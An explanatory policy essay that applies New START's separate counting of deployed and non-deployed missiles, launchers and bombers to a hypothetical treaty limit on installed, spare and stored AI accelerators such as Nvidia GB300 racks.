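# Deployed and non-deployed arms in New START as a model for counting installed and stored AI accelerators

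## What would a limit on AI chips count, and why might it matter whether they are running?

New START, the nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia that was in force from 2011 to February 2026, put one ceiling on deployed missiles and bombers and a higher one on launchers and bombers, whether deployed or not. A limit on AI chips could similarly distinguish chips running in data centers from those in warehouses or under repair. No treaty limits AI chips today, so any such distinction has to be designed by analogy. The design has to start with what an AI chip is and what it needs to run.

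An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for the calculations used to train and run AI models. The best-known kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU). The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026) explains that a GPU can perform many calculations at once, which an ordinary processor (CPU) cannot. Google designs its own accelerator, the tensor processing unit (TPU), for narrower work, mostly operations on large matrices. Accelerators need very fast memory close by, or they sit idle until data arrives.

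### From chip to cluster

To run, an accelerator needs a board, CPUs, a network, cooling and a great deal of electricity. For example, Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, which cloud companies began to put into service in 2025, is a rack (a cabinet of servers delivered and powered as a unit) that holds 72 accelerators.

Nvidia mounts the accelerators on modules together with CPUs. Lenovo, which sells a version of the rack, lists two modules per server, each with one CPU and two accelerators. Lockwood, a writer on supercomputer hardware who photographed a GB300 board at Nvidia's 2025 conference, describes a single board with two CPUs and four accelerators, each in its own socket and individually replaceable. The layout hardly matters for computing, but it might matter for counting because it determines whether the smallest part a technician swaps is one accelerator, a pair, or a whole server.

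The server is a flat tray about 4.4 centimeters high that weighs 29 kilograms and contains four accelerators. Eighteen of these trays slide into the rack, along with nine trays of network switches. The switches run NVLink, Nvidia's short-range network for connecting accelerators. Nvidia gives the network's total capacity as 130 terabytes per second, or about 1.8 per accelerator, which is fast enough for all 72 accelerators to work together on one large model.

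A second network joins racks into a cluster. It gives each accelerator 800 gigabits (a tenth of a terabyte) per second, which is on the order of ten times slower than NVLink, but it makes very large training runs possible. In October 2025 Microsoft announced a cluster for OpenAI's work with more than 4,600 GB300 accelerators, or about 64 racks. The cluster uses NVLink within each rack and connects the racks with InfiniBand, a type of network common in supercomputers. Microsoft says the same layout can extend to tens of thousands of accelerators.

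Lenovo rates the rack's power draw at 135 kilowatts, with peaks of up to 155. *What you need to know about AI data centers*, by Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI hardware, gives about 10 kilowatts as common for a rack that is not used for AI. Fans alone cannot remove so much heat from so small a space, so liquid flowing through metal plates on the chips carries off about 90% of it, and air takes the rest. Nvidia's *Hardware* guide to the preceding model, the GB200, describes shelves of power supplies that convert the building's alternating current to direct current at about 50 volts, a metal bar that distributes it to the trays, and pipes that run the height of the rack.

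The building has to provide more than the rack itself draws. Working from the specifications of GB200 systems, Epoch AI estimates that switches and management machines outside the servers add 14% to the servers' power, and that cooling, lighting and electrical losses add a further 40% at peak. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts server power for the GB300 at 1,944 watts per accelerator. If the same overheads apply to it:

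72 × 1,944 W ≈ 140 kW for the servers

140 kW × 1.14 × 1.4 ≈ 223 kW for the facility

So one rack needs about 220 kilowatts of power supply and matching cooling. A powered slot is a place in a data center with the electricity, cooling and network connection to run one accelerator. A GB300 rack needs 72 powered slots, and it computes nothing while it is stored in a warehouse, even if it is fully assembled and cabled.

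### Why anyone would limit chips

People who want an international limit fear that companies and governments are racing toward AI that nobody will be able to control, and chips are the part of that race that outsiders can most easily find and count. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a ban on large training runs and bring every sizeable group of AI chips under monitoring. The treaty would limit training and unmonitored clusters, but it would not cap the total number of chips a country may own.

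No limit like this is in force or close to being adopted. In *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend*, Hsiao (2026) reported in September that President Trump had rejected a slowdown of AI development. Hsiao also reported that the executive who had proposed the slowdown conceded that a verifiable US-China limit might not be achievable. A month later, in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) were still discussing what pressure might bring China to agree to a limit.

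Chip export restrictions are limits that one country imposes on another. In March 2026, US officials were considering a cap on how many H200s, an older Nvidia accelerator, each Chinese company could buy, according to Bloomberg's *US Mulls Capping Nvidia H200 Sales at 75,000 per Chinese Buyer* (2026). Such a cap counts chips at the point of sale, regardless of whether the buyer then runs them or leaves them in a warehouse.

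### A unit for unlike chips

Under the plan Bloomberg described, shipments of a similar chip from Nvidia's competitor AMD would have counted toward the same allowance of 75,000. Counting one for one is reasonable when two chips are about equally powerful, but not across generations, since 75,000 GB300 accelerators have about two and a half times the computing power of 75,000 H200s.

Another question is which chips to include. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a taxonomy of ways to verify AI agreements through hardware, assumes that an agreement must specify the types of chip it tracks. It covers only accelerators, leaving out consumer graphics cards and CPUs. Scher and colleagues doubt that there is a clear line between AI chips and others, and would instead decide what to include by the combined computing power of a group of chips.

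Both approaches need a common measure, and the usual one is the H100-equivalent. It expresses the computing power of any set of chips as a number of Nvidia H100s, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database calculates it this way:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (peak dense 8-bit operations per second of one chip ÷ the same figure for an H100)

"8-bit" is the precision with which the chip handles each number. The H100's figure is 1,979 trillion operations per second. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's newest top-tier AI supercomputers deployed for the first time* gives 0.36 exaFLOPS, or 360,000 trillion operations per second, for a full GB300 rack. Each rack therefore counts as about 182 H100-equivalents, or 2.5 per accelerator.

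A treaty would have to specify that it counts dense performance. Nvidia's specification sheet lists 720 petaFLOPS for the same rack at the same precision, exactly double the dense figure, because it is calculated for the case where half the numbers are zeros that the chip can skip. Using that figure would put the rack at 364 H100-equivalents. The choice between 8-bit and 16-bit numbers matters less. Scher and colleagues define their unit with 16-bit operations, of which an H100 performs 989 trillion per second, but the H100 and the GB300 both run at half their 8-bit speed in that format, so the ratio between them stays the same.

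| | Accelerators | H100-equivalents | Server power |
|---|---|---|---|
| One GB300 accelerator | 1 | 2.5 | 1.9 kW |
| Server tray | 4 | 10 | 7.8 kW |
| Rack | 72 | 182 | 140 kW |
| Microsoft's cluster of October 2025 | about 4,600 | about 11,600 | about 9 MW |

Scher and colleagues would forbid any group of chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s outside a monitored site. Two of the rack's eighteen server trays would together exceed that limit.

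Epoch AI calls the unit an imperfect proxy because chips in use often perform below their specifications, and by different amounts. The unit also leaves out memory. A GB300 rack has about 20 terabytes of accelerator memory, as much as 250 H100s, but counts as only 182 H100s when measured in operations per second. Scher and colleagues therefore apply their threshold to memory as well as speed. For a limit on a country's total stock, operations per second are probably good enough, provided everyone uses the same definition.

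### Owned and running

H100-equivalents are based on specification sheets, so a GB300 rack counts as 182 whether it is serving customers or still in its crate. A total in H100-equivalents therefore does not by itself show how many of the chips are in use.

The same goes for the best public figures. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's cumulative stock at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, a total that has since grown, and calculated that the chips alone would draw over 10 gigawatts. Epoch AI aims to count chips once they are delivered and ready to install, whether or not they are online. In its estimates of what the big AI developers use, it assumes that a chip starts running between half a quarter and two quarters after Nvidia sells it. Some accelerators are therefore always out of use, even if no one has set out to build a reserve.

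Suppose two countries, A and B, each own 3,000 GB300 racks containing a total of 216,000 accelerators, equivalent to about 546,000 H100s. Country A runs all of its racks, while Country B runs 2,000 and keeps the other 1,000 in boxes.

A single count of chips owned treats the two countries alike, although A has 50 percent more computing power running and needs roughly 670 megawatts to B's 450. B also gains nothing under such a limit by leaving racks in their boxes, because they use up its allowance just as running ones would.

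A limit that counts only running chips has the opposite fault, because it leaves stored chips unlimited. If the limit were 364,000 H100-equivalents, Country B would already comply, and Country A could comply by switching off 1,000 racks and keeping them. Each country would then have 182,000 H100-equivalents in reserve and could keep buying more. If the agreement collapsed, each could raise its computing power by half as soon as it found somewhere to plug the racks in. Arms control specialists call this breakout, a rapid rise above a treaty's limits using items held in reserve. Scher and colleagues raise a version of this worry about their own draft. They acknowledge that, because it lets existing chips remain, a country that decided to violate the agreement might move too quickly for others to stop it.

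Country B would need about 220 megawatts of power, plus cooling and networking, to run its 1,000 spare racks. The boxed racks are worth nearly as much as running ones if it has an empty hall ready, but if it has to build the hall first, the other side has some warning.

Some idle accelerators are spares for repairs rather than part of a reserve. Lenovo recommends that buyers who want next-day repairs keep spare trays on site equal to 2% of their order. For a country with 3,000 racks, that is 1,080 spare server trays containing 4,320 accelerators, as many as in 60 full racks. Counting these spares as part of a stockpile would penalize ordinary maintenance, but exempting them would let a government avoid the limit by calling its stockpile spare parts.

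It makes sense to sort accelerators into three groups. *Installed* accelerators are in a position where they can run, under whatever test the parties adopt. The *spare pool* consists of accelerators kept to replace failed ones, together with the failed ones under repair. *Stored* accelerators are all the others that have an owner. The boundary between the spare pool and storage is the least clear, because a spare tray and a stored tray may be the same model on the same shelf and differ only in the owner's purpose for them.

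A treaty can cover possession and use in a single phrase. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, restricts who may "own or operate" certain AI chips. Setting separate numerical limits for possession and use is harder, because every chip then needs a status as well as an owner. Negotiators of nuclear treaties faced a similar problem with missiles that were out of their launchers.

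## How did New START separate deployed from non-deployed arms?

New START counted missiles and launchers separately, and the status of both usually depended on whether the missile was inside the launcher. Missiles come out of their launchers for maintenance, and submarines and bombers spend long stretches in shipyards and repair shops. A treaty that limits these arms therefore has to specify whether an empty silo counts, and whether the missile removed from it still does.

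The treaty covered land-based missiles with a range of more than 5,500 kilometers, ballistic missiles on submarines, and long-range bombers equipped for nuclear weapons. A launcher is the silo, submarine tube or vehicle that a missile is fired from. Bombers have no separate launcher, so each counted as one item.

### Three limits, one inside another

Article II of the treaty, whose formal title begins *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*, gave each country seven years, until February 2018, to get within three limits:

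- 700 deployed missiles and bombers
- 1,550 warheads on those missiles and bombers
- 800 missile launchers and bombers, deployed and non-deployed together

New START's warhead limit treated missiles and bombers differently. For missiles, the parties counted the reentry vehicles (the cones that protect warheads during descent through the atmosphere) mounted on each one. Each deployed bomber counted as one warhead, however many it could carry. Neither country normally keeps nuclear weapons loaded on its bombers, so a count of the weapons on board would have been zero. Christopher Ford, a former State Department official, calculated in *The “New START” Agreement* (2010) that the 60 US nuclear bombers of the time could carry 1,136 weapons but would count as 60. Warheads in storage did not count toward the limit.

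The limit of 700 sits inside the limit of 800, as the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022), a report for the US Congress, explains. The first limit counts missiles and the third counts launchers, but every deployed launcher holds exactly one deployed missile, so the two tallies of deployed items always match. If D is the number of deployed launchers and bombers and N the number of non-deployed ones:

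D ≤ 700

D + N ≤ 800, so N ≤ 800 − D

The treaty therefore set no fixed allowance for non-deployed launchers and bombers. A country with 700 deployed could have another 100 non-deployed, and a country with 550 deployed could have 250. But no country could deploy more than 700, even if it had none that were non-deployed.

The US force plan of April 2014 used both limits in full:

| | Deployed | Non-deployed | Total |
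|---|---|---|---|
| Launchers for land-based missiles | 400 | 54 | 454 |
| Submarine tubes | 240 | 40 | 280 |
| Bombers | 60 | 6 | 66 |
| Total | 700 | 100 | 800 |

The 40 non-deployed tubes belonged to two submarines that the Navy expected to have in overhaul at any time. The 54 non-deployed launchers on land were 50 empty silos and four test launchers. New START let each country choose its own mix within the treaty's totals, whereas its 1991 predecessor, START I, had set separate sub-limits on the warheads of certain kinds of missile.

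### What made a launcher or a missile deployed

The definitions are in the Protocol, which is part of the treaty. The US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, written for the Senate, goes through all 90 of them. A launcher for land-based missiles is deployed if it contains a missile and is not a test launcher, a training launcher or a launcher at a space launch facility. A submarine tube is deployed if it contains a missile, the submarine has been launched, and the tube is not meant for testing or training. A missile is deployed if it is in a deployed launcher, and non-deployed anywhere else.

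In *Does “New START” Fumble Reloads and Rail-Mobile ICBMs?* (2010), Ford complained that these definitions are a bit circular because a non-deployed launcher is one without a deployed missile, and a deployed missile is one in a deployed launcher. But a launcher only has to contain a missile, of any status, to count as deployed, so the definitions ultimately rest on something a person at the silo could check.

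New START classified test launchers, training launchers and launchers at space launch facilities as non-deployed because of their purpose or location, whatever they contained. A missile in a test silo was also non-deployed. A country already at the limit of 700 could therefore load a missile for a test without first taking another out of service, although the test silo still counted toward the limit of 800.

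Soft-site launchers, which are fixed land-based launchers other than silos, were neither deployed nor non-deployed and did not count against the limits, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's summary of the treaty. A nuclear-equipped bomber was non-deployed only if it was a test aircraft or was at a repair or production facility.

| Item | Status | Counts toward 700 | Counts toward 800 |
|---|---|---|---|
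| Ordinary silo with its missile | Both deployed | 1 (the missile) | 1 (the silo) |
| Ordinary silo, empty | Non-deployed | 0 | 1 |
| Test silo with a missile in it | Both non-deployed | 0 | 1 (the silo) |
| Soft-site launcher used for tests | Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Missile in a storage bunker | Non-deployed | 0 | 0 |

The treaty also defined when an item first became subject to it. A missile did when it first left the factory, a silo when workers first installed and closed its door, and a submarine's tubes when the submarine first entered the water. Some missiles were moved and stored whole, and others, including every US type, in stages. For missiles kept in stages, the first stage counted as the missile, so storing a missile in pieces did not exempt it from the treaty.

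A country could remove a launcher from the count only by eliminating or converting it, so an empty silo still counted. To eliminate a silo, the country could dig it out, blow it up, fill it with gravel, or use a method of its own that it might have to demonstrate to the other side.

### Missiles out of their launchers

New START did not count stored missiles toward any of its three limits. A country could have up to 700 deployed missiles and any number of non-deployed ones, as long as it declared them.

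The treaty restricted non-deployed missiles to the places listed in Article IV, including submarine bases, storage and repair facilities, test ranges and factories. They could also be in transit between these facilities, for at most 30 days per trip. Each missile had a unique identifier, usually its production serial number, and the parties kept a shared database of each missile's location. According to the Congressional Research Service, a single missile seen at an unlisted facility, or at a listed facility other than the one in the database, would have been a violation. The other side could prove the violation without knowing the total number of missiles.

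The reasoning was that a missile is of little use without a launcher. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* (2026) argues that stored missiles mattered less strategically because the treaty limited non-deployed launchers. The two countries also agreed to prohibit systems designed to quickly reload a launcher after it has fired.

### The rule it replaced

START I, which expired in December 2009, dealt with the same problem by ignoring the contents of most launchers. According to the treaty text published by the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (1994), each deployed launcher was "considered to contain" one deployed missile. If a crew took a missile out and left it at the base without installing another, the removed missile still counted as being in its silo.

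Under START I, each country counted the other's launchers, assumed a missile in each, and multiplied by an agreed number of warheads for that type of missile. This rule was easy to apply because silos and submarines are large and hard to hide, and nobody had to find out which of them were loaded. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the treaty during the Cold War, when neither trusted the other's word much.

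Over time, though, the count of deployed launchers came to include 196 U.S. launchers with no ballistic missiles in them. The United States emptied 50 silos of Peacekeeper missiles by 2005 and another 50 of Minuteman III missiles by 2008, but it did not destroy the silos, so all 100 still counted as deployed. It also converted four Trident submarines to carry cruise missiles. Their 96 former ballistic missile tubes still counted as deployed launchers, even though they could no longer hold a ballistic missile.

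A missile in storage could count as deployed. The rule required one deployed missile for each tube that counted as deployed, so if a fleet had 336 such tubes but only 312 missiles on board, 24 stored missiles also counted as deployed. The remaining stored missiles were non-deployed, even if they were identical to those 24, because the number of stored missiles that counted as deployed depended only on how many of those tubes were empty.

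New START removed these anomalies by counting a launcher as deployed only when it held a missile. The treaty kept part of the old approach for launch canisters, the sealed tubes used to transport and launch some missiles. A canister counted as containing a missile from the time it left the facility where it was loaded until the missile was launched or removed for elimination.

New START's more accurate count required more paperwork. Taking a missile out for maintenance did not affect the totals under START I, but under New START it changed the status of two items, and the owner had to report these changes within five days.

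### A submarine in overhaul and a silo under maintenance

On 1 March 2021, the United States had 651 deployed missiles and bombers, 1,357 warheads, and a total of 800 deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers.

Suppose a Trident submarine with 20 loaded tubes enters a shipyard for a long refueling overhaul. The crew first unloads the missiles, so all 20 become non-deployed and drop out of the count of 651. The tubes also become non-deployed, but they stay in the total of 800 because the submarine still exists and will return to sea. The warhead count falls by the number of warheads the missiles were carrying. In March 2021 the United States had 912 warheads on 206 deployed submarine missiles, or about 4.4 each, so unloading a typical submarine would lower the warhead count by about 89.

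When technicians lift a Minuteman III out of its silo for maintenance, the missile and the silo both become non-deployed, but the silo still counts toward the limit of 800. The warhead count falls by one because US land-based missiles carry one warhead each.

| | Deployed missiles and bombers (limit 700) | Warheads (limit 1,550) | Non-deployed launchers and bombers | All launchers and bombers (limit 800) |
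|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2021 | 651 | 1,357 | 149 | 800 |
| Submarine enters overhaul | 631 | about 1,268 | 169 | 800 |
| Missile also leaves its silo | 630 | about 1,267 | 170 | 800 |

The number of missiles in storage has risen by 21, and no limit applies to it. If technicians put a different missile into the silo the same afternoon, the silo is deployed again and the first missile stays in storage.

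The moves also free places under the lower ceiling. With 630 deployed, the United States could have loaded launchers or returned bombers to service, up to 70 in total, from the 170 non-deployed ones it already had without exceeding the 700 limit. But it could not have built a new silo without first eliminating an existing launcher or bomber. Under START I, neither the overhaul nor the maintenance would have freed any places.

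### What the ceiling of 800 was for

When Presidents Obama and Medvedev outlined the treaty in July 2009, they planned only two limits, one on missiles and bombers and one on warheads. Negotiators later added a third limit. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis*, its purpose was to restrict breakout by constraining how many empty launchers and idle bombers a country could keep available. Without it, a country could have complied with the limit of 700 by emptying silos and keeping them ready, much as a country could comply with a limit on running chips by switching off racks.

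Under the ceiling, a country that broke out by filling every launcher it legally had could reach 800 deployed launchers at most, but the size of the increase depended on how many it had already deployed. It would be a seventh for a country starting from 700, and nearly a half for one starting from 540, the number Russia had in September 2022.

Some critics thought this still left too much in reserve. The Federation of American Scientists, which tracks nuclear forces, objected to the 50 empty silos in the 2014 plan in *Obama Administration Decision Weakens New START Implementation*. A senior defense official had told the Associated Press that the Pentagon had never before kept a substantial number of land-based missiles on standby. The Federation also argued that the silos used up half of the country's 100 non-deployed places, leaving less room for submarines and bombers in repair. The figure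 of 100 assumes exactly 700 deployed, but the United States usually had fewer and so had more room.

The objection about the reserve itself is harder to dismiss, since keeping those silos was a deliberate choice. Several members of Congress had pressed the Pentagon to keep all 450 operational silos, even if some had to stand empty. But the empty silos don't offer a quick route to breakout, since the Federation estimated in *The Aftermath*, published after the treaty expired, that putting missiles back into the 50 silos would probably take several years.

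Ford criticized the 800 limit for covering launchers rather than missiles, which let each side keep any number of spare missiles with any number of warheads on them. Ford conceded that this mattered little for silos, because the other side knows where they are and watches them closely. Ford worried more about mobile launchers, because they are hard to find and, on the assumptions of earlier agreements, a crew might reload one in under four hours. Russia was building mobile missiles, while the United States had none. The agreement against rapid-reload systems partly addresses this concern, but it restricted equipment and left the number of spare missiles unlimited.

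Ford also found a possible gap in the definitions. The Protocol describes a mobile launcher as a launching mechanism together with the "self-propelled device" that carries it. A railway car cannot move without a locomotive, so a launcher on one might not qualify as a mobile launcher. Ford warned that a country could exploit this to build an "add-water-and-stir" breakout force, with launchers and missiles parked separately and neither counted. Ford admitted there was a decent argument the other way. The Protocol's general definition of a launcher covers any device intended or used to contain, prepare and launch a land-based missile, and a loaded railway car would seem to fit it.

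Another kind of reserve fell outside the limit of 800. To comply with New START, the US Navy disabled four of the 24 tubes on each of its 14 Trident submarines, which removed 56 launchers from the count. In the podcast episode *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026), arms control specialists Jeffrey Lewis and Aaron Stein discussed whether the Navy might restore them. Lewis had the impression that the modification was fairly reversible, but he said it was hard to get details from the Navy. If it is reversible, the United States had legally eliminated launchers that it could bring back.

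### The last totals and the end of the treaty

The two countries exchanged totals every six months. TASS's *Russia, US exchanged weapons counts under New START Treaty in September* (2022) reported that in October 2022 the Russian Foreign Ministry released the figures for 1 September. These figures were the last that both sides exchanged.

| 1 September 2022 | United States | Russia | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
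| Deployed missiles and bombers | 659 | 540 | 700 |
| Warheads | 1,420 | 1,549 | 1,550 |
| Non-deployed launchers and bombers | 141 | 219 | 800 minus deployed |
| All launchers and bombers | 800 | 759 | 800 |

Both countries had well over 100 non-deployed launchers and bombers. A fixed limit of 100 would have put both in violation, but both complied with the nested ceilings. A different limit constrained each country. Russia could add only one more warhead but 41 more launchers, while the United States could add 130 warheads but no launchers.

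Six months earlier, the United States had reported 686 deployed missiles and bombers, again within a total of exactly 800. A net 27 launchers and bombers had therefore moved from deployed to non-deployed between March and September. START I's totals would not have shown most ordinary changes of this kind.

Russia had blocked inspections in August 2022, before that exchange, and the United States formally found it in non-compliance the following January, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New START Fact Sheet* (2024). Russia announced on 21 February 2023 that it was suspending the treaty, and it had stopped sending notifications by the next month, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces Under New START*. The United States still published its own totals for 1 March 2023. The Arms Control Association lists them as 662 deployed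 missiles and bombers, 1,419 warheads and, again, 800 launchers and bombers in all.

The treaty allowed one extension of up to five years, which the parties used in 2021. In September 2025 President Putin offered to keep observing the three limits for a year after the treaty ended. The United States did not take up the offer, and New START expired on 5 February 2026.

Two days later Lewis and Stein discussed a report that American and Russian envoys had informally agreed to stay within the limits for six months while they began talks on a new treaty. Lewis doubted that this would restrain either side. The agreement included no inspections or agreed definitions, so what counts as a deployed weapon becomes "whatever I want it to be." The limit of 700 is hard to apply when a country can decide for itself whether a loaded launcher is for testing or for use.

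Formal talks did not follow. *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that in late September the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said negotiations should have begun "yesterday" because they would take a long time and need experts. On 19 November 2026 Presidents Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen for 80 minutes with nuclear weapons on the agenda. They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but announced no limits. In December, the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (Kimball, 2026) reported that the United States was still not negotiating with Russia or China. Daryl Kimball wants Washington and Moscow to resume work on a successor to New START, and wants the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France to freeze the size of their nuclear forces in the meantime.

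## Is a stored chip like a missile, a launcher or a bomber?

New START had three rules for arms in storage. A missile in storage counted toward none of the limits. A mobile launcher in storage, without its missile, counted toward the limit of 800. A nuclear-equipped bomber in storage counted toward both the 800 and the 700, as if it were in service. Before a treaty can apply New START's rules to AI chips in a warehouse, its drafters have to decide which of these weapons a chip resembles.

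### If the chip is the missile

Physically, a chip is most like a missile, and the powered slot is like its launcher. A chip in a slot would count as installed and fall under the lower ceiling. The higher ceiling would apply to slots, full or empty, because New START applied its higher ceiling to launchers. Stored chips would have identifiers and declared locations, but there would be no limit on their number.

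The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which sets no cap on a country's stock, treats chips in general similarly. Each country would have 120 days to inventory its chip clusters and gather them in declared facilities, and would have to give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. Scher and colleagues cite START I as a precedent, whose parties exchanged the locations of their declared arms in a classified agreement.

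The missile comparison requires a count of slots as well as chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a registry in which owners would list their chips and the chips' locations, and another for data centers, including those without AI chips that could be repurposed to hold them. One possible threshold is a power draw of 1 megawatt, enough for about 1,000 H100s. Registering a data center without AI chips is the nearest equivalent to counting an empty silo.

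### If the chip is the launcher

A chip can be compared to a missile silo, with its programs as the missiles, because it stays in service as the programs are replaced. Under this comparison, a running chip would count toward both ceilings, while a warehoused chip would count only toward the higher one, like an empty silo. A broken chip would keep counting until its owner destroyed it by an agreed procedure.

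This puts a firm limit on stockpiles, but it makes "loaded" hard to define. A person at a silo can see whether it holds a missile, whereas a chip can go from idle to busy in a fraction of a second with no visible change. If only busy chips counted as loaded, an operator could lower its installed count by pausing jobs on the day of the count. Negotiators could avoid this by counting any chip in a powered slot as loaded, but that would make the slot the launcher and the chip the missile again.

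### If the chip is the bomber

Bombers have no launchers, so their status depended on their purpose and location. Under the Protocol, only test aircraft and bombers at repair or production facilities were non-deployed. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* confirms that storing a bomber did not change its status. The Protocol defines storage facilities for bombers, but Article IV allowed non-deployed bombers, other than test aircraft, only at repair and production facilities.

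New START counted nuclear bombers as deployed even while the United States stored them at Davis-Monthan Air Force Base in Arizona to await conversion or elimination. The United States sealed some of them against dust, humidity and sunlight, and the treaty provided for Russian inspectors to put tamper-proof seals on their weapons bays. The parties still treated each bomber as based elsewhere and only visiting Arizona, and each one counted toward all three of the treaty's limits.

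START I was stricter still and counted every nuclear-equipped bomber except test aircraft as deployed, even during repairs. New START made an exception for bombers under repair only if the repair facility was outside an air base, so a bomber undergoing maintenance at its own base remained deployed. The owner also had to declare the site as a repair facility, although it could do other work there.

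The bomber rule would count every chip in a warehouse or on a data center workbench as installed, but not a chip at a declared repair depot. A finished bomber was non-deployed while it was still at the factory, so a new rack at the assembly plant would be non-deployed too. Oddly, the rack would then count as installed once it was moved to a warehouse.

### Three chips, three sets of ceilings

| Chip treated as | Running in a data center | In a warehouse | At a repair depot |
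|---|---|---|---|
| Missile | Lower ceiling (its slot counts toward the higher one) | Neither | Neither (its empty slot still counts toward the higher one) |
| Launcher | Both | Higher only | Higher only |
| Bomber | Both | Both | Higher only |

The differences are large. Country B, from the earlier example, owns 216,000 accelerators and runs 144,000 of them. Suppose that 4,000 of the others are at a repair depot, leaving 4,000 empty slots, and that the remaining 68,000 are in a warehouse. If B has no other empty slots, the totals are:

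| Chip treated as | Count under the lower ceiling | Count under the higher ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Missile | 144,000 chips | 148,000 slots |
| Launcher | 144,000 chips | 216,000 chips |
| Bomber | 212,000 chips | 216,000 chips |

With a lower ceiling of 150,000, B would comply if chips were counted like missiles or launchers, but it would exceed the ceiling by 62,000 if they were counted like bombers. If chips were counted like missiles, B could also put another million in its warehouse without changing any of its totals.

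### Which comparison fits best

The missile is the best model for classifying a chip as installed or stored. Technicians can move a chip from one slot to another, and it computes nothing outside a slot. An inspector could also, in principle, check whether a chip is in a slot without knowing what it is computing or why its owner bought it.

Treating chips like missiles would also place the limit on installed chips, which are the easiest for outsiders to see. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) draws on work by the arms control scholars Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who contrast missile silos with biotechnology. Silos are large, fixed and fairly easy to recognize, while a fermenter might be making beer, vaccines or biological weapons. Daley places AI clusters in between. Their power, cooling and networking needs can reveal where they are, but the same cluster may serve both commercial customers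 and military programs. A boxed chip gives off none of these signs. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, satellites can reliably detect data centers above about 10 megawatts but may miss smaller ones.

The analogy between slots and launchers is much weaker than the one between chips and missiles, because companies routinely build data centers for ordinary business, which nobody does with missile silos. A hall designed for ordinary racks also can't run a GB300 rack without new power and cooling, so counting slots would require recording what each can support. And a small number of chips might not need a data center. One GB300 server tray draws 7.8 kilowatts, about as much as a home charger for an electric car, although it would still need liquid cooling.

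New START exempted spare missiles from its numerical limits, which was tolerable because the treaty also limited launchers. A similar exemption for stored chips would lack that safeguard unless negotiators limited the number of slots in which chips can be installed.

A GB300 rack is like a bomber in that it arrives as a finished unit, and the hall it goes into doesn't have to be built for that rack alone. An air base likewise serves many aircraft, and New START required deployed bombers to be based at air bases without limiting the number of parking places. The bomber rule would also be easier to administer, because a registry of which building each chip is in would usually be enough. Under the missile rule, someone would also have to know whether the chip is in a slot.

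Racks, more than chips, arrive finished, so the bomber rule might suit complete racks. A treaty would still have to deal with spare boards and trays.

A bigger objection is that the bomber rule nearly abolishes the distinction between installed and stored chips. It would count a boxed rack as installed even if its owner had nowhere to plug it in for a year. The lower ceiling would then cover almost every chip owned, except those under repair. That might appeal to a government worried about breakout, but a single ceiling on all chips would do much the same with fewer definitions.

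The repair exception would also invite abuse. If owners had New START's freedom to declare repair facilities that do other work, a company could put a few workbenches in a large warehouse and call it a repair depot. The chips inside would then count only toward the higher ceiling, not the lower one. New START allowed each country no more than ten test bombers, because test bombers were exempt from inspection. A similar cap on chips at repair depots would limit how many a company could exclude from the lower ceiling this way.

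The most workable version probably combines two of the treaty's rules. A chip's status would depend on whether it is in a powered slot, as a missile's depended on its launcher, but a stored chip would count toward the higher ceiling, as an empty launcher did. New START didn't treat any one weapon exactly this way, but the combination keeps the treaty's purpose of limiting what a country can bring into service quickly. It would work without a limit on slots, though one could be added.

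### Where all three comparisons fail

Some critics think no such comparison can work. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that counting and capping is a "category error" because AI is a general-purpose capability rather than a class of weapons. They point out that one model can draft a legal brief in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon "with no inspectable change in inventory." They say the AI model Claude largely wrote the section that makes this argument.

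Dodge and Hochberg are right that a count of chips doesn't show what the chips are doing. New START could deal with aircraft that had two uses by requiring visible differences between nuclear bombers and those converted to carry only conventional weapons. Identical racks can run permitted and prohibited work, so inspectors may have no comparable difference to look for. But this is mainly an objection to limits on particular uses. A ceiling on chips applies whatever the chips are used for. Dodge and Hochberg themselves want the United States to deny China chips through export controls, which also depend on somebody keeping track of the hardware.

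A more practical problem is that chips differ in computing power. Every deployed missile counted as one toward the limit of 700, whatever its size, but a GB300 has the computing power of 2.5 H100s and Google's TPUv7 that of about 2.3, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*.

New START's separate limit on warheads offers a partial remedy. The *Article-by-Article Analysis* describes a "warhead" under the treaty as a unit of account, not a physical item, and an H100-equivalent could be the unit of account for chips. Assigning a fixed value to each chip model would be closer to START I, which used an agreed number of warheads for each type of missile. But New START's warhead limit left out stored missiles. If a chip treaty left stored chips out of its limit on H100-equivalents, it would treat a warehouse of H100s the same as one with the same number of GB300s.

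Chips also far outnumber launchers and bombers. Baker (2023) concluded in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems of verifying an AI agreement could be reduced to a level that nuclear arms control had managed. Baker was thinking especially of AI development that relies on thousands of specialized chips, whereas a ceiling on national stocks would cover millions. *How to Catch a GPU* puts the world total at 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or about 13,000 for each launcher or bomber that the United States and Russia declared in September 2022.

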